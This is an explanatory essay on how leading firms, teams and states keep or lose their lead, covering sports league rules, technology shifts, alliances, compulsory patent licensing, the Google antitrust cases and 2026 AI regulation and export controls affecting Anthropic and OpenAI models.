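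Governments can influence both how fast an advantage grows and how soon its holder is displaced. Jones and Kim, in *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality*, model entrepreneurs whose incomes grow until an outside innovator displaces them. In the model, the World Wide Web and lower top tax rates increase inequality because they make entrepreneurs' incomes grow faster. Subsidizing research and making it harder for established firms to block new inventions both reduce inequality by bringing displacement sooner.

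### Sports leagues that help the losers

American sports leagues use several rules to keep their teams evenly matched. Drafts of new players favour the worst teams. Many leagues also have salary caps, which limit each team's total player pay, and revenue sharing, which moves money from rich teams to poor ones. Economists have found that these rules often work less well than their designers hoped.

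In 1956 Simon Rottenberg argued that baseball players would end up with the teams that valued them most, whichever team first held the rights to them, because a poor team could profit by selling its best players. If he was right, a draft has more effect on who gets paid than on which teams win. Similarly, an inventor can sell a leading company the technology that might have unseated it.

Teams can also waste their draft picks. Cade Massey and Richard Thaler found that American football teams greatly overvalued the earliest picks. In the years they studied, the last pick of the first round was, on average, a better bargain than the first pick because the player cost so much less. A bad team could often have improved faster by trading its early pick for several later ones.

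A draft also gives weak teams a reason to lose. Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon compared basketball seasons with different draft rules. When a worse record brought a better chance of a high pick, teams that could no longer reach the playoffs lost more often than expected for their ability. The effect disappeared in the 1984–85 season, when every team that missed the playoffs had the same chance of the first pick.

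Revenue sharing can widen the gap between rich and poor teams. Suppose one more win is worth $4 million to Anna's big-city team and $2 million to Ben's team, and every win for one is a loss for the other. The league then makes each team give 20% of its revenue to the other. A win now brings Anna $3.2 million directly but reduces her share of Ben's revenue by $0.4 million, so it is worth $2.8 million. The same calculation gives $0.8 million for Ben. His incentive to buy better players has fallen from half of Anna's to less than a third. Stefan Szymanski and Stefan Késenne showed in 2004 that sharing ticket revenue can make a league less balanced in this way.

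Rodney Fort and James Quirk concluded in 1995 that an enforceable salary cap was the only one of these measures likely to make teams more equal while keeping the weaker ones in business. A cap directly weakens the feedback by limiting how much of its winnings a rich team can spend on players.

However, more recent estimates are not clear evidence that caps work. American football and ice hockey both have strict caps, but Lopez, Matthews and Baumer estimate that football teams keep more of their relative strength between seasons than ice hockey teams do. Baseball, which has no cap, falls between them. The sports differ in many other ways, including how long players stay at their best, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of a cap.

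Leagues without drafts can have very long periods of dominance. Bayern Munich won eleven German football titles in a row from 2013 to 2023, and either Celtic or Rangers won every Scottish title from 1986 to 2025. European football also has strong feedback, because the best clubs qualify for international competitions and can spend the prize money on better players. The American rules may therefore limit dominance more than the studies of each rule suggest, although American leagues also differ in having no relegation.

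### New generations of technology

Most industries have no scheduled resets, but a new technology may cause one. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found that nearly every new generation of machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon brought a new market leader, even though the old leaders invested heavily in the new designs. The components changed little but fitted together differently, and the old leaders' engineers kept relying on what they had learned from earlier machines. For example, engineers at Kasper Instruments dismissed a new Canon machine as a copy of their own and missed the changes that made it more accurate.

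An established company may also delay a new product because it would take sales from an old one. Mitsuru Igami estimated that this explained more than half of the gap between established disk-drive makers and newcomers in adopting a smaller type of drive. The established companies moved more slowly even though they had lower costs and a strong reason to act before their rivals.

Leaders are more likely to survive a change of technology if they own something else that customers still need. Mary Tripsas found that established makers of typesetting machines often produced worse machines than newcomers did after such a change. Mergenthaler Linotype survived several of these changes, partly because printers wanted the typefaces it owned.

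AI has already had a partial reset of this kind. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI took the lead with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Google kept its advertising revenue, data centres and custom chips, and its models have since taken first place several times. A new training method would probably affect today's leaders similarly, making some of their expertise obsolete but leaving them their computing power and customers. A small rival would come close to parity only if the method needed far less computing power, and even then the leaders could use it at a larger scale.

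### Why rivals fail to unite

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state threatens to dominate the others, they will resist by forming alliances, building up their own forces and copying its methods. Scholars developed the theory mostly from modern European history, in which coalitions formed against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight historical studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Usually, one state came to dominate most of the others. The researchers also looked for attempts at resistance, because states may have resisted as balance-of-power theory predicts but failed for other reasons.

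Coalitions against a leading state can fail for several reasons. An alliance protects every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. States often cannot tell which rival is the real danger, or they fear a weak neighbour more than a strong but distant power. The leader can also offer some states a share of its conquests.

A coalition against the strongest state can lose its advantage if just one member defects. Suppose the strongest state has 40% of all military power and four rivals have 15% each. Together the rivals outmatch it by 60 to 40. If one stays neutral, their advantage shrinks to 45 to 40, and if one joins the strongest state, the other three trail by 45 to 55. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, emphasises how rising powers divide their opponents by making offers to individual states and bribing officials.

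Copying the leader often fails as well, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people within it, who try to block the changes. In a related article the same year, Wohlforth and eight colleagues concluded that dominance becomes likely when a leader can govern conquered territory well enough to gain strength from it and no major new powers enter from outside. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States entered and helped restore the balance.

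These cases refute the claim that a balance always returns, but they cannot establish how often coalitions succeed, because they are not a random sample. They also all predate nuclear weapons, which let a state deter a much richer rival without allies.

Whether states unite against a leader also depends on how it behaves. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often united against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power. When naval and economic power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers mainly want access to markets, so other great powers have less reason to fear for their territory. A country that led in AI and sold its services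 widely might meet little resistance for the same reason, even as its customers became dependent on it.

Coalitions can also create the next leader. Kaufman and colleagues point out that states resisting one dominant power may help another rise. Something similar happened when phone makers adopted Google's Android software to compete with Apple's iPhone, and Google now controls the operating system on most of the world's smartphones.

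### Making a leader share its inventions

A government can interrupt a lead by requiring the leader to license its patents. The best-known American example is a 1956 settlement with the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network and made its own equipment. The government had accused Bell of shutting other manufacturers out of the market. Bell agreed to license all its existing patents without charge, including those for the transistor and for inventions unrelated to telephones.

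Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and compared how many later inventions built on each. The settlement produced a lasting increase in innovation. In an earlier version (2017), they put the increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

However, the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Licensing shared Bell's knowledge, but Bell still ran the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own factories, so a rival could use its patents and still have few customers. In a later study, Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19% after the government broke up Bell in 1984, and that companies unrelated to Bell produced the increase.

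During the First World War, the United States licensed German-owned patents to American companies. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used data on nearly 130,000 inventions to compare areas of chemistry with and without these licences. They estimate that licensing increased American invention by 20%.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany was 28% higher in the fields where the United States had licensed German patents. Opponents of compulsory licensing argue the opposite, that inventors will do less research if others can use the results. The true effect may be larger, because wartime demand had led to licensing in fields with weaker prospects. Competition from American companies may have given the Germans a reason to work harder.

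Licensing can therefore increase invention without narrowing the leader's advantage. Suppose American chemists had produced half as many inventions as German chemists. If the American total then rose by 20% and the German total by 28%, the Americans would produce 47% as many. The German result comes from a single wartime seizure, and inventors who expected the government to license every important patent might respond differently.

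By itself, an order to license patents would do little to narrow a lead in AI. Developers protect their most valuable knowledge mainly by keeping it secret, and a rival given a full description of a training method would still need the computing power to use it. An order to share trained models would transfer much more.

### The cases against Google

The recent American case against Google over its search business shows how cautious courts can be about larger interventions. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He also let it continue paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, although he banned exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He held back partly because AI chatbots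 had begun to compete with search engines, and the prospect that new technology would reset the market made drastic legal intervention seem less necessary.

Mehta later limited the default deals to one year. Rivals can now bid for the default position every year, but Google can use its existing profits to outbid them. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state governments told the appeals court that without a ban Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The states want the court to stop Google's past wins from compounding into future ones.

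Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the court to uphold the monopoly ruling and bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the ruling, arguing that competing on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

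In a separate case about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law and declined to break it up. She instead limited its ability to favour its own services over rivals' (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, considers the remedies in both cases too weak for the offences. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. He acknowledges that Google originally overtook AltaVista, Lycos and other search engines by making a better product, but the courts objected to how it kept its lead.

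The search case has already taken more than six years. In that time, a leader that started level with its rival would become nearly twice as large if the log gap between them grew by 0.1 a year, and about 20 times as large if it grew by 0.5 a year. An antitrust case this slow could restrain a slow-growing monopoly, but it would probably come too late to stop an AI company from pulling far ahead within two or three years.

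### What AI rules do to a lead

American state laws on advanced AI mostly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that New York developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. Neither law limits a developer's size, computing power or lead over competitors.

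New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes that in about every ten minutes. The laws could still affect a lead indirectly. If customers left or regulators acted because of an incident report, the developer could lose far more than the fine. Published safety frameworks might also help smaller companies learn how the leaders manage risk.

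Export controls tend to protect a lead by slowing diffusion. In the example from Sytsma's model where the lead levels off at 1.65 times, controls that halved the follower's catch-up rate would raise that level to 2.7 times. American controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole, so they help the United States stay ahead without favouring one American developer over another. They may become less effective if they encourage China to make more of its own chips.

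In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a leading American AI company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

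The government was worried about cybersecurity. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Fable 5 became widely available again on 30 June, after 18 days. Mythos 5 returned only for a small group of government-approved American organisations.

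The 18-day withdrawal interrupted Anthropic's sales more than its research, because its American employees could still use the withdrawn models. Its older models also stayed on sale. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year normally grows about 12% in 18 days, so the loss could have been large if every product had been affected. Anthropic was leading public rankings again by late October. The withdrawal also kept rivals from training their models on Fable 5's answers during those 18 days, which may have slightly slowed their copying.

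OpenAI, Anthropic's closest American competitor, faced restrictions too. ABC News reports that the company limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. A rule that delays several leaders equally does little to change their order, though it may help developers in other countries. Foreign customers who lost access overnight also had a new reason to find a supplier outside the United States.

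President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Such a delay postpones sales, but the developer can still use the new model in its own research. If AI greatly speeds up research, a longer wait before release could give the leader a bigger private advantage over rivals that must rely on public models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research affects the feedback from models into research more directly, though two weeks is very short.

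### Rules that protect the leader

Regulation can also strengthen a leader by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on compliance. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The start-up would have less left for research, and investors might decide not to back it at all.

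Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, affected the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the law taking effect in 2018, websites had cut their use of these companies by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration in this market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained ground on smaller competitors. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that after the law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half.

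A privacy law is an imperfect guide to AI safety rules. Websites probably dropped small companies partly because they feared liability for how those companies used personal data, and a law that covers only the largest AI developers would create less of that risk. New York's revenue threshold also exempts the start-up in the example. For a company just above the threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue, a burden that would seldom be decisive.

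Approval requirements could entrench leaders more than disclosure rules do. A developer with government contacts and a large legal staff may get permission sooner, and officials may trust a company they already know. The approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had access to better models than their competitors did. If such restrictions lasted for years, they could create leads among companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

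### The cost of holding a leader back

Slowing the leader can also slow its followers. In Gan's example, where the follower relies mostly on copying, stopping the leader for a year would let the follower draw level, but the follower would advance only 30 steps instead of 60. The leader would lose 60 steps. If each step meant better medicines or safer software, both companies' customers would be worse off, although a slower pace would be a benefit if the steps were dangerous.

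Removing a model directly harms its users, including people who defend computer systems. Anthropic says these defenders use the abilities at issue in the Fable 5 dispute every day. Attackers lose the model too, but they may switch to one from another country.

A country that restrains only its own front-runner also risks losing the lead to a foreign rival. A short delay is unlikely to change who leads. Even if all American AI development had stopped for the 18 days of the withdrawal, China would have closed less than a tenth of its average lag of seven months. A delay of several months would be more serious, and other countries would have to accept similar limits to keep the lead from changing hands.

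Requiring the leader to share its technology would narrow the gap without stopping its research, as the Bell settlement did. But an AI company that had to share its strongest model would give rivals the ideas behind it and also its abilities, including any ability to attack computer networks. If the model's weights then leaked, nobody could recall them. Forced sharing, the measure that best restores competition, could therefore create the danger that led the government to restrict Fable 5.
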